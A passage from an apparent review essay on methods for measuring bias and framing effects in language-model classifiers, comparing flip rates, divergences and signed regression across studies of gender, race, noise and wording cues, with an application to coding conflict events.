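Yang and colleagues used signed regression to look for gender bias in two Qwen3 models. They asked the models whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They then swapped the gendered words and measured the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse". A swap from male to female counted as +1, and the reverse as −1. All figures in the table are relative to a matched paraphrase.

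| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess flip rate | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Excess Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| β (log-odds of "professor") | −0.52 | −0.49 |

Changing the person in a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%, a shift of about 0.5 in log-odds, but flipped barely any more labels than a paraphrase did. The log-odds were usually too far from the boundary between labels for a shift that small to change the label. Their standard deviation was roughly 15 to 20, so even if they followed a bell curve centred on the boundary, a shift of 0.5 would move only about 1% of biographies across it.

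Sample size also matters. In a second set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant (*p* = 0.09), but the divergences and the regression still clearly detected the effect.

Seven extra flips per 1,000 biographies is a small problem for someone who uses only the labels, even though β is highly significant. The regression shows that the models associate women with nursing, which could affect many more labels if the biographies said less about the person's work. It doesn't show that the association is unreasonable, since most nurses are women and a reader might make the same inference from a vague biography.

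A signed measure would also have helped with DiscrimEval, where Yang and colleagues compared the sizes of demographic and paraphrase shifts but not their directions. They write that the regression doesn't fit that test as well, because the test compares each group with one reference profile and has no pairs of opposite edits. A simpler option would be to average the signed difference between the demographic shift and the paraphrase shift over the 70 scenarios.

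### How often each measure detects an effect

The true effect size is unknown in real data, so Yang and colleagues also compared the measures by simulation. They started with the two Llama models' real log-odds for the MedPerturb patient descriptions. They added random noise to imitate a paraphrase, and noise of the same size plus an extra random disturbance to imitate the edit under test. They varied the size of the extra disturbance and ran each combination 1,000 times.

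For the question about visiting a clinic, both divergences detected moderate disturbances almost every time. The flip rate detected them in about 5% of runs, which is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

The simulation probably exaggerates the gap for many classifiers. It drew each yes-or-no answer at random according to its probability, which adds noise to the flip rate but not to the divergences. AfroConfliBERT, which doesn't sample its labels, wouldn't have that noise. The simulated disturbance was also equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds, so the results apply to edits that make a model's answers more erratic, and less to a cue that consistently pushes them one way.

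Two other summaries of the labels did even worse when one answer was very common. Mutual information measures how much knowing the answer before the edit helps predict the answer after it, and the phi coefficient (φ) is the correlation between the two. High values are supposed to mean that the answers are stable. But if a model answers "yes" to every question before and after the edit, its mutual information is zero, the same as for a model whose second answers are random.

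Something similar happened with the question of whether patients needed resources such as laboratory tests. The smaller Llama model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions. In the simulation, neither mutual information nor φ ever detected a disturbance on this question, however large, while the divergences still worked well. In the real data, removing the patient's gender flipped one fewer answer than the paraphrase did, and that one answer changed φ by 1.00, half of its full range.

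Flip rates can also understate framing effects in event coding. If a model already labels 95 of 100 reports as violence against civilians, adding "unprovoked" can flip at most five more to that label, however strongly the word affects the model, but the label's log-odds can still rise for all 100.

### When noise pushes one way

Random errors can shift labels in a consistent direction, so a consistent direction alone doesn't show that a cue caused the flips. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* by adding typing errors and other surface noise to text.

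Their benchmark, FABLE, has 3,822 responses written by a language model to questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, two named employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the model is asked who lacked the stamina. Four models then judged whether each response favoured the first person, favoured the second or was neutral. Ryu and colleagues count a verdict for either person as biased.

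They gave the judges the same responses with five kinds of noise:

- typing errors
- informal spelling, such as "u" for "you", with fillers such as "lol"
- missing punctuation and capital letters
- informal spelling with particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah"
- the first three combined

None of these changes was meant to alter the content. The table shows results at the intensity Ryu and colleagues consider closest to real messages, where most words had a 30% chance of a typing error.

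| Judge | Flip rate, typing errors | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Flip rate, combined noise | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | 12.3% | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | 6.3% | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | 1.8% | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | 2.1% | 28 | 38 |

After typing errors, Llama's verdicts changed from neutral to biased 120 times as often as the reverse. The exact ratio is unreliable because only two verdicts changed from biased to neutral, but the direction held when Ryu and colleagues repeated the combined noise with three other random seeds, which gave ratios between 68 and 96. The pattern also doesn't depend on a few unusual questions. The 3,822 responses come from only 42 questions with different pairs of names, and in the original run, changes towards bias outnumbered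 the reverse on 41 of them and tied on the other.

The two steadier judges had far fewer flips, and GPT-5.4's were close to balanced, so noisy text does not inevitably cause the imbalance. The imbalance is worst in the judges that flip most.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, while it may need only a few surviving words to reach a biased one. This is plausible, but two other explanations also fit Llama's results.

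One possible explanation is that its neutral verdicts had smaller margins. Typing errors changed about 11.4% of its neutral verdicts and 0.12% of its biased ones. In the simple margin formula, symmetric noise would produce these rates if the margins were 1.2 times the noise for neutral verdicts and three times the noise for biased ones. The judges returned only labels, so the study can't test this explanation.

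The other explanation is that noise makes Llama default to the answer it already tends to give. On clean text, it chose the second person twice as often as the first. Under combined noise, 258 of its 288 changes from neutral were to the second person. It also switched from the first person to the second 135 times, and only 48 times in the other direction. Ryu and colleagues also conclude that noise seems to amplify an existing preference.

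The study didn't check whether the new verdicts matched the stereotype, or use human reviewers to confirm that the noisy texts kept their meaning. So it shows that noise makes some judges take sides more often, but not that they become more prejudiced.

Matching a control to an edit by the number of changed words doesn't guarantee that the two are equally disruptive. Typing errors at a higher intensity altered 58% of the words and caused 528 changes from neutral to biased across the four judges, while combined noise at the realistic intensity altered 47% of the words and caused 530.

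### Comparing direction in both arms

If event coding works in a similar way, Gemma might shift towards the label "violence against civilians" after any edit, because it already favours that label. In a framing test, adding "unprovoked" would then shift labels from battles to violence against civilians, as expected, even if the word's meaning had no effect.

To rule this out, researchers need to record the direction of flips in the neutral arm too. The net shift is the number of flips to violence against civilians minus the number away from it, divided by the number of reports. In the opening example, Model B's net shift after "unprovoked" was (19 − 1)/200, or 9%. A neutral edit might flip 17 labels in the same 200 reports.

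| Neutral flips to violence against civilians | Neutral flips to battle | Excess flip rate | Excess net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 9 | 8 | 1.5 points | 8.5 points |

The excess flip rate is the same in both cases. In the first, almost all of the shift towards the label "violence against civilians" also happens without the cue. In the second, the neutral flips nearly cancel out, so the word "unprovoked" probably pushes the model towards that label. To test the difference, a researcher can score each report +1, 0 or −1 under each edit and compare each report's two scores.

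Opposite cues such as "unprovoked" and "in self-defense" should move labels in opposite directions if the model responds to their meaning, and in the same direction if it is merely drifting. Muki and Owolabi tested both kinds of phrase on the same events, so their data could show which happened. This check is imperfect because phrases of different lengths may cause different amounts of drift.

### When the probabilities are hidden

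A transition table needs only labels, so researchers can make one for any model. Divergences and signed regression on log-odds need probabilities, which researchers can get from models they run themselves but not from many commercial ones. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini models stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. Some of OpenAI's models still return them, but an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's user forum, indicates that reasoning models do not.

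Partial access to a model's word probabilities can be enough for a simple question. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini yes-or-no questions and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. Probabilities are available only for these models' most probable first words, and for one version of the prompt, "yes" or "no" was sometimes not among them.

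Another option is to run the same text many times and count the labels. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests this for closed models, though it is much less efficient. By the sample-size formula used for the conflict study, detecting a fall in a label's share of runs from 95% to 85% would take about 140 runs of each version of a report.

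The easiest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is, but its answer may barely change even when its labels flip. In the conflict study's Cameroon results, changed verbs flipped 14.3% of AfroConfliLLAMA's labels, while its average confidence shift was 0.00 for that edit and every other type. Delegitimising phrases flipped 37.5% of OLMo's labels and moved its average stated confidence by less than half a point.

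*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that the near-maximum confidence of small models is worse than ordinary overconfidence, which a researcher could correct by rescaling the scores. If almost every answer has the same score, rescaling can't recover which answers were less certain. Sometimes a model gives no usable score. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a paraphrased prompt left Mistral 7B with almost no readable confidence scores on three of five datasets.

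Even an informative confidence score may be too unstable to measure a small shift. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that two models' stated confidence was very good at separating right from wrong answers to 100 trivia questions. But when they reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, the scores for the same answers changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. A framing effect that lowered confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 would be only slightly larger.

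Language may also matter, since local reports of African conflicts aren't always in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and answer probabilities matched accuracy about equally well on a multiple-choice test in English. In African languages, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 0.56, and answer probabilities by 0.43.

The best evidence in favour of stated confidence comes from newer commercial models. Hsiao warned models that they had been overconfident and had them argue for both answers before choosing. Prompted this way, recent GPT models gave stated confidence that held up better than a probability-based score when rating summaries became more subjective. Older models lost accuracy under the same instructions. In a framing test, a model that has to argue both sides may also be less easily swayed by the word "unprovoked",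 so the result wouldn't apply to the same model with an ordinary prompt.

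## What have controlled studies found in other tasks?

Controlled tests on other tasks give mixed results. Rewriting a dilemma to stress a particular value changes about twice as many of a model's decisions as paraphrasing it does. Changing a patient's race or sex does not change many more answers than rerunning the same prompt. The results differ partly because of the cues themselves and partly because the studies used different controls.

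### Values, time and vivid wording

Hwang and colleagues built FRAGILE, a set of 24,070 decisions between two options. The decisions come from existing collections of moral dilemmas, medical triage cases, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, such as a judge's duties and a friend's. Language models then reworded them with three kinds of frame:

- Value-laden narration retells the scenario so that it stresses one value, such as security or personal freedom. "A post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".
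- Temporal framing stresses the immediate effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other.
- Vivid wording turns one option into a scene of physical action, so "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

The control was a paraphrase made by translating the text into another language and back. Three open models answered every version ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority answer counted as the decision.

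| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B: frame | Llama: paraphrase | Mistral 7B: frame | Mistral: paraphrase | Qwen2.5 7B: frame | Qwen: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9% | 18.0% | 36.3% | 21.4% | 47.2% | 21.5% |
| Temporal framing | 30.2% | 23.3% | 23.0% | 15.9% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| Vivid wording | 17.4% | 18.5% | 8.6% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Value-laden narration flipped more decisions than the paraphrase did in every model and all four domains, by 6 to 32 percentage points. Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than the paraphrase did.

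The result for temporal framing depends heavily on medical triage, where it flipped between 55% and 79% of decisions, at least 31 points more than the paraphrase did in each model. In the other three domains, Llama's excess over the paraphrase was never above 3 points, and Mistral's was negative in two of them. Only Qwen had a clear excess in all four domains. Time also matters most to the correct answer in triage. When the task is to decide which patient to treat first, words such as "immediately" and "right now" are relevant information, so a model that responds to them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

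The frames had another advantage over the paraphrases in changing the models' choices. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option each model chose and then slanted the text towards the other one, whereas a paraphrase favours neither option. The flip rates therefore show how easily an account slanted against a model's choice can change that choice. They would be lower for a mixture of slants, because some frames would then reinforce the original choice.

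### Flips with large and small shifts

Counting only flips where the model's probabilities shifted substantially excludes near-ties, where a small change was enough to flip the label.

| Frame | Large-shift flips after the frame | Large-shift flips after the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 30.5% to 36.4% | 3.9% to 17.8% |
| Temporal framing | 20.0% to 21.7% | 2.7% to 15.6% |
| Vivid wording | 8.2% to 13.2% | 1.0% to 10.1% |

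The ranges cover the three models. By this measure, even vivid wording had some effect beyond that of paraphrasing. In Llama, 9.2% of decisions flipped with a large shift after vivid wording, compared with 1.0% after a paraphrase. The total flip rates looked the same because paraphrasing caused more flips with small shifts.

These figures need some caution, because the paper defines the size of a shift in two ways, one of which gives half the value of the other. Its 0.3 threshold for a large shift could therefore mean a change of 15 or 30 percentage points in an option's probability. For the framed texts, it must mean 15 points. Qwen's value-laden texts have a mean shift of 0.687 and a standard deviation of 0.714. A measure that runs from 0 to 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.46 with that mean, so the scale must run from 0 to 2. There is no such check for the paraphrases, and if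 Hwang and colleagues used the other definition for them, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of framing. The paper also gives two figures for Llama's large-shift flips after value-laden narration, 30.5% in one table and 20.9% in others, both well above the paraphrase's 3.9%.

### Do the rewritten scenarios keep the facts?

Flips in FRAGILE are framing effects only if the rewrite describes the same situation as the original. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score how well every rewrite kept the facts, from 1 to 5, and they replaced or discarded those below 3. A rewrite could score 3 with one or two minor details added or dropped. Value-laden texts averaged 4.4 and the other two kinds averaged 4.9. Three human raters gave similar scores.

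A rewrite can score highly and still change the facts. Hwang and colleagues print one example of each of the three frames, all with full marks, and two of them change something that matters. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". In the version that stresses security, the disaster is "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it". In the original, the sacrifice would also work, but other actions might too. It would therefore be reasonable for a model to choose the sacrifice only in the security version. In another example, an option to fund a community's "immediate needs" becomes one to fund its "enduring needs", which is a different policy.

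The frames and paraphrases may also differ in how much text they change. Hwang and colleagues' instructions for value-laden narration specify about the same length as the original, but they describe no such rule for the paraphrases and don't report how many words either kind of edit changed. Retelling a whole scenario probably changes more words than translating it into another language and back, so the paraphrase flip rate may be too low a baseline. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased patient descriptions more heavily, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A difference of that size could explain part of the 15- to 26-point gap for value-laden narration, but probably not all.

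### Larger and closed models

FRAGILE's appendices cover two small closed models.

| Frame | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| Temporal framing | 18.8% | 31.5% |
| Vivid wording | 7.3% | 15.8% |

The three frames rank in the same order as in the open models. Temporal framing again had its strongest effect in triage, where it flipped 62% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, compared with 3% to 15% in the other collections. Hwang and colleagues report no paraphrase rates for these two models, so a flip rate of 30.5% could reflect a large framing effect if paraphrases flipped 10% of decisions, or a small one if they flipped 25%.

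The results for Llama 3.1 70B look like an error. The reported flip rate is between 85% and 87% for all three frames, including vivid wording. A model choosing at random between two options would flip only half the time, so the 70B model would have had to reverse its answers systematically under every frame. For value-laden narration, the four categories of flips and non-flips also add up to 151% instead of 100%. These figures can't show whether larger models are more or less susceptible to framing.

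Hwang and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect. Instructing the models to judge objectively raised overall flip rates from between 22% and 32% to between 51% and 53%, about what random choice would give. Steering the models' internal activity towards their own stated values, and away from directions associated with time and vividness, lowered the rates to between 13% and 21%. It isn't clear that steering made the models resistant to framing in particular, because the paper has no paraphrase rates for the steered models. Their decisions were steadier but not always more accurate. On role conflicts, Mistral's accuracy with value-laden texts fell by 18.8 points.

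### Pain and the identity of the patient

Doctors in the United States have tended to give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Some prompts stated the patient's identity and others implied it with a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid and, in some cases, how much.

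The table shows how often four small open models changed their decision about a strong opioid when the prompt stated the patient's race and sex. The control was a repeat run of the same prompt with a different random seed.

| Model | Same patient, different seed | Different patient, same seed | Different patient, different seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 5.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
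| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Most of the models appear steadier when the patient changes, if the first two columns of results are compared, because a shared seed removes much of the randomness. When the seed differs in both arms, a new patient changes the decision only slightly more often than a repeat run does. A framing test that fixes the seed for its edits therefore needs to fix it for its neutral control too.

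A larger second study tested 17 configurations of 14 models on 50 cases written by a clinician. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. Across all combinations of configuration, question and cue type, changing the patient flipped a median of 0.5 percentage points more answers than a repeat run did, and at most 4.2 points more.

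This result is more convincing because a repeat run is the weakest kind of control. An effect barely larger than the variation between repeat runs is unlikely to exceed the variation caused by a paraphrase.

However, flip rates are poor at detecting modest effects when a model samples its answers. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men. If that shift is the same in every case, it raises the expected flip rate by only 0.103², or about one percentage point, according to the formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues. Young and Matthews therefore also compared average answers. The second study, which also reran the first study's cases, made 1,386 comparisons with the White male patient, and none remained significant after correction for the whole set. Six were significant after a correction within one configuration,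 and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered an opioid more often, which is the opposite of the human pattern.

The evidence against an effect is strong for pain ratings and weaker for opioid offers. On the 50 cases, the data rule out a difference of more than about a quarter of a point in any pain rating. They can't rule out a difference of ten percentage points in 9 of the 238 comparisons of opioid offers. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no one else could be offered one much more often.

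In a pilot for the pain study, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. Changing who the patient was then made almost no difference, because the answer was already in the text. If a conflict report includes the statement "the victims were unarmed civilians", a test might miss a model's sensitivity to framing for the same reason.

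Gemma gave slightly higher pain ratings to patients with other names than to the two White men, but almost all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. Ratings for other patients were 0.13 points higher than for Greg Baker and 0.01 points higher than for Todd Walsh. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker, they could have mistaken a reaction to his name for a bias against White men.

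The study's main weakness is its narrow task. Each model saw one short prompt and had to answer in a fixed format with a single sentence of explanation, so the study could have missed biases that appear in longer notes or conversations. The closed models were also among their companies' cheaper ones, so the results may not apply to the strongest models. Gemma's results also varied with how it was run. It recommended the high dose for the White man 6% of the time on a local computer and 31% through an online service that stored the same model at higher numerical precision. The software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause.

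### Separating gender from the name

The flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% in *EQUITRIAGE* come from swapping a patient's gender and first name together. To find out which change mattered, Young and Matthews repeated the test on two of the five models, changing only the gender or only the name. The name-only swap kept the patient's gender and race, for example by replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, so it works as a kind of neutral control.

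| Edit | DeepSeek-V3.1: flip rate | DeepSeek: ratio | Gemini-3-Flash: flip rate | Gemini: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

The ratio compares flips to a less urgent rating for women with flips to a less urgent rating for men, so 1 means no preference. For DeepSeek, changing one woman's name to another's flipped almost as many ratings as changing the patient's gender, but only the gender change shifted the ratings in a consistent direction.

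Gemini's results are odd, because changing one feature flipped more ratings than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender reinforce each other and make the rating more stable. A simpler explanation may be that Gemini ran on one online service in the main test and another in the follow-up. The follow-up produced 28,038 ratings, three for each of the 9,346 patients, which covers its three edits but not the original texts. The follow-up therefore seems to have compared edited texts rated on the second service with originals rated on the first. The third edit, which removed the name and gender but kept the age, had a similar flip rate of 18.0%. If switching services changed many ratings by itself, that would explain why all three rates are so close.

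### How often do identical texts get different ratings?

Gemini's rate of 0.4% between identical runs comes from only two changes in 499 pairs of ratings. Young and Matthews didn't repeat this test for the other four models, but another condition in the study gives some indication of how often those models' ratings change when the text doesn't. For that condition, they removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced gendered pronouns with "they". By their description, this makes the two versions of each patient identical, so any difference between the ratings must come from something other than the text.

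| Model | Flip rate after the gender and name swap | Flip rate with identical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano changed clearly more ratings after the gender swap than on identical texts. The other three models were so unstable on identical texts that their flip rates don't show that they reacted to gender. This instability is surprising at a temperature of zero and seems too large to come from rounding differences alone. The comparison is imperfect because removing the age also removes medical information and may leave some cases closer to the boundary between two ratings.

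DeepSeek's results show why the direction of flips matters. When the gender was swapped, it rated the woman as less urgent in about 82 of every 1,000 pairs and the man as less urgent in about 38. When the texts were identical, the split was about 60 to 60. The total number of flips hardly changed, so the excess flip rate was only 0.1 points. That figure alone would not reveal the strongest gender effect in the study, which was about 44 more flips per 1,000 pairs against women than against men.

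The effect was largest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Part of this difference may reflect real illness, since a patient's sex gives some information about the likely cause of chest pain. But doctors have also tended to underestimate heart disease in women, and a model trained on medical writing could have learned that mistake. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

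Telling the models to ignore demographics barely changed the flip rates of Gemini and DeepSeek, but raised Mistral's from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. This result and the similar one in FRAGILE are reasons to test such an instruction before adding it to a prompt for event coding.

### Names, nonsense words and numbers

The same question about controls arises for search systems, which assign scores instead of labels. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, used a version of ColBERTv2 to score how well professional profiles matched searches such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" The profiles were identical except for the person's first name. For each part of the search, the system finds the closest match in the profile, then adds up the match scores.

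For comparison, Kong also made several other changes to the profiles.

| Change | Example | Average change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Name to invented word | Emily to Zephyrox | 13.7% |
| Name to another name | Emily to Lakisha | 11.4% |
| Institution | Harvard to Stanford | 4.7% |
| Adjective | dedicated to committed | 3.4% |
| Number | ten to another number | 1.5% |

Changing a name had more than seven times the effect of changing a number, but slightly less than replacing the name with an invented word. Either comparison alone would be misleading, because numbers are too familiar to show how the system reacts to an unusual word, and an invented word also removes the person's recognisable name. A name's racial and gender associations helped predict how it affected part of the score, but so did its letters, and Kong couldn't separate the two.

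The same problem affects the neutral edits in the conflict study, which include changes such as "two" to "three". If changing a number also has little effect on language models, those edits set too low a baseline for judging the effect of a rarer word such as "unprovoked".

In Kong's study, changing a name affected the scores for small words such as "who" and "is" more than those for words such as "experienced", but numbers and invented words produced this pattern at least as strongly. Kong had considered the pattern a possible distinctive sign that the system was reacting to a person's identity. An earlier unpublished version of the study seemed to support this, because the pattern was much stronger for names than for adjectives or institutions. However, that version had left out a step in the scoring, and a programming error had spoiled the number control. Correcting both mistakes barely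 changed the main result for names, from 1.43 to 1.44, so rechecking that result would not have exposed the problem.

The comparison is limited because each kind of change used only five pairs of words, the scoring differed from standard ColBERTv2, and a change in score may not alter which profile appears first.

### Hidden and named sources

*Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested cues closely related to provenance phrases such as "according to state media". Four models rated their agreement with statements on political, social and health topics, in 192,000 assessments. The prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to another language model or to a person of a particular nationality. The models mostly agreed with one another when no source was given. When the prompt attributed the same statements to a Chinese person,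 all four agreed with them less, including a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The model sees the same claim with and without an author, so the hidden-source condition controls for the claim's content but not for the effect of naming any author at all. Any attribution makes the prompt longer, presents the claim as someone's opinion and may suggest that the source is relevant to the task.

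A neutral attribution, such as "written by a person", would separate the effect of mentioning any author from the effect of the author's nationality. Suppose average agreement is 90% with no source, 86% with "a person" and 80% with "a person from China". Of the ten-point drop, four points come from mentioning an author at all and six from the nationality. Comparing two nationalities directly has a similar benefit, since both prompts contain an attribution of about the same length.

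For conflict reports, the equivalent control would be "according to a news report". Comparing it with "according to state media" would show whether the model's labels change because of the state's involvement or because of any mention of a source. A change isn't always a bias, because readers have good reason to trust some sources less than others. But in event coding, changing the label because of the source would be a mistake if the report left no doubt about what happened.

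### Why some cues exceed their controls

The table lists the studies that compared a cue with a control. All figures are flip rates except those for the search system, which are changes in a score.

| Study and cue | Control | With the cue | With the control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues: value-laden narration | Paraphrase | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% | Some rewrites change the facts |
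| Hwang and colleagues: temporal framing | Paraphrase | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% | Urgency is relevant in triage |
| Hwang and colleagues: vivid wording | Paraphrase | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% | Amount of changed text unknown |
| Young and Matthews: stated race and sex, opioid decision | Repeat run | 5% to 19% | 3% to 18% | Six cases, short fixed answers |
| Young and Matthews: gender and name, triage | Identical texts without name, age or gender | 10% to 44% | 1% to 64% | Control also removes the age |
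| Kong: first name, search score | Invented word | 11% | 14% | Five pairs of words |
| Kong: first name, search score | Different number | 11% | 2% | Five pairs of words |

The cues that most clearly flip more answers than neutral controls do are those that give the model a reason to choose differently. A retelling that stresses security makes one side of a dilemma look stronger, and "right now" makes a patient's case look more urgent. Names and vivid verbs mostly don't change the reasons for each option. Yang and colleagues found that gender swaps on medical exam questions also flipped only slightly more answers than matched paraphrases did.

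Another factor is how easily the model's label can change. In the margin formula, the excess flip rate is largest when the margin is half the push from the cue, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. When the answer is already in the text, as in the pilot of the pain study, even a strong cue may not flip any labels. Labels can change more easily on dilemmas without an agreed answer.

The test's design also matters. FRAGILE's frames always pushed against the model's first choice, while changing gender or race may push some answers one way and some the other. These opposing effects partly cancel out in a flip rate, as they did for DeepSeek in triage.

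In event coding, adding "unprovoked" is more like the value-laden retellings than a change of name, because it is a comment on the act that the model has to classify. Adding "state-run media reported that" changes only who describes the act. In the Nigerian results, "unprovoked" flipped more than twice as many labels as the state-media phrase, which fits this distinction.

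## How can one check that a label rests on the event?

To check that a label rests on the event, a researcher has to change the event itself and see whether the label changes with it. Stable labels under different framings are not enough on their own, because a classifier that always answers "battle" also has a flip rate of zero.

Most shortcuts are harder to spot than a constant answer. A model might use only who took part, and label any report that mentions both soldiers and separatists as a battle. Its labels would often be right in Cameroon, and adding "unprovoked" to a report would never change them, but it would mislabel every killing of a captured separatist.

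Ordinary test results don't easily reveal whether a model relies on the actor's identity instead of the event. In Nigeria, AfroConfliBERT applied the label "violence against civilians" 31 percentage points less often to events involving state forces than to other events. Muki and Owolabi treat this gap as bias in favour of the state, but an army fighting insurgents may also take part in more battles. Among events that ACLED codes as violence against civilians, the model applied the label to those involving state forces only four points less often, a gap that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). This comparison still can't show whether the model relies on the actor's identity, because state forces and armed groups commit different kinds of acts. An edit can test this by keeping the soldiers in the report and changing only what they did.

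### Edits that should change the label

The contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues built in 2020 consist of such edits. These invented examples apply the idea to ACLED's categories.

| Original report | Edited report | Correct label before | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers raided a camp and killed two armed separatists in a gunfight. | Soldiers raided a camp and killed two unarmed residents in their beds. | Battle | Violence against civilians |
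| Rebels ambushed an army patrol on a forest road. | Rebels ambushed a bus full of farm workers on a forest road. | Battle | Violence against civilians |
| Students marched through the town. | Students marched through the town and stoned the shops. | Protest | Riot |
| Police arrested forty opposition members, who appeared in court the next day. | Separatists seized forty opposition members. | Strategic development | Violence against civilians |

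The original report has to describe a clear-cut event. In one worked example from Muki and Owolabi's prompts, labeled as a battle, security forces raid a separatist hideout and kill three fighters, which makes it a good starting point. In another example with the same label, police kill a "suspected" Boko Haram fighter, with no mention of a fight or a weapon. If a model already labels that report as violence against civilians, changing the suspect to an unarmed resident can't show whether the label depends on the event.

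The label also has to change to the right category. A model that switches from "battle" to "riot" when an edit makes the victims unarmed has responded to the change but still gives the wrong label.

Results on these edits can be interpreted only by comparing them with results on neutral edits. The table shows four hypothetical classifiers that choose between the labels "battle" and "violence against civilians".

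| Classifier | Label changes when it should | Label changes after a neutral edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "battle" | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Responsive but unstable | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Stable but often unresponsive | 65% | 5% | 60 points |

The difference is zero for any classifier that ignores the text, whether it always gives the same answer or answers at random. But the last two classifiers have the same difference despite very different faults, so a study should report both rates.

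A large difference can still come from a keyword. A model may have learned to associate "unarmed" with violence against civilians, regardless of who was unarmed. Varying the wording helps detect this, as does a test sentence such as "Soldiers killed two armed separatists in a gunfight while unarmed villagers hid nearby", which contains the keyword but still describes a battle.

Researchers can also vary a fact and a framing cue independently, which gives four versions of each report. The invented figures below are one model's log-odds for the label "violence against civilians" over "battle".

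| | No cue | "Unprovoked," added |
|---|---|---|
| The men fired on the soldiers | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| The men were unarmed | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The fact shifts the log-odds by 5.0 and the cue by 0.8, and all four labels are correct. If a second model gave log-odds of −0.4 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.4 and 1.6 in the bottom row, the fact would shift them by 0.8 and the cue by 1.2. The cue would flip the second model's label on the gunfight. A flip rate would count that flip, but it wouldn't show that the word "unprovoked" shifted the log-odds more than whether the victims were armed.

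Muki and Owolabi counted every change of label as instability, so their framing test can't show how well a model responds to changed facts. AfroConfliBERT doesn't give a constant answer, since it matched ACLED's label on at least 94% of events in each country. It is still unknown whether its label would change if the text said the dead men had no weapons.

### Papers with broken reasoning

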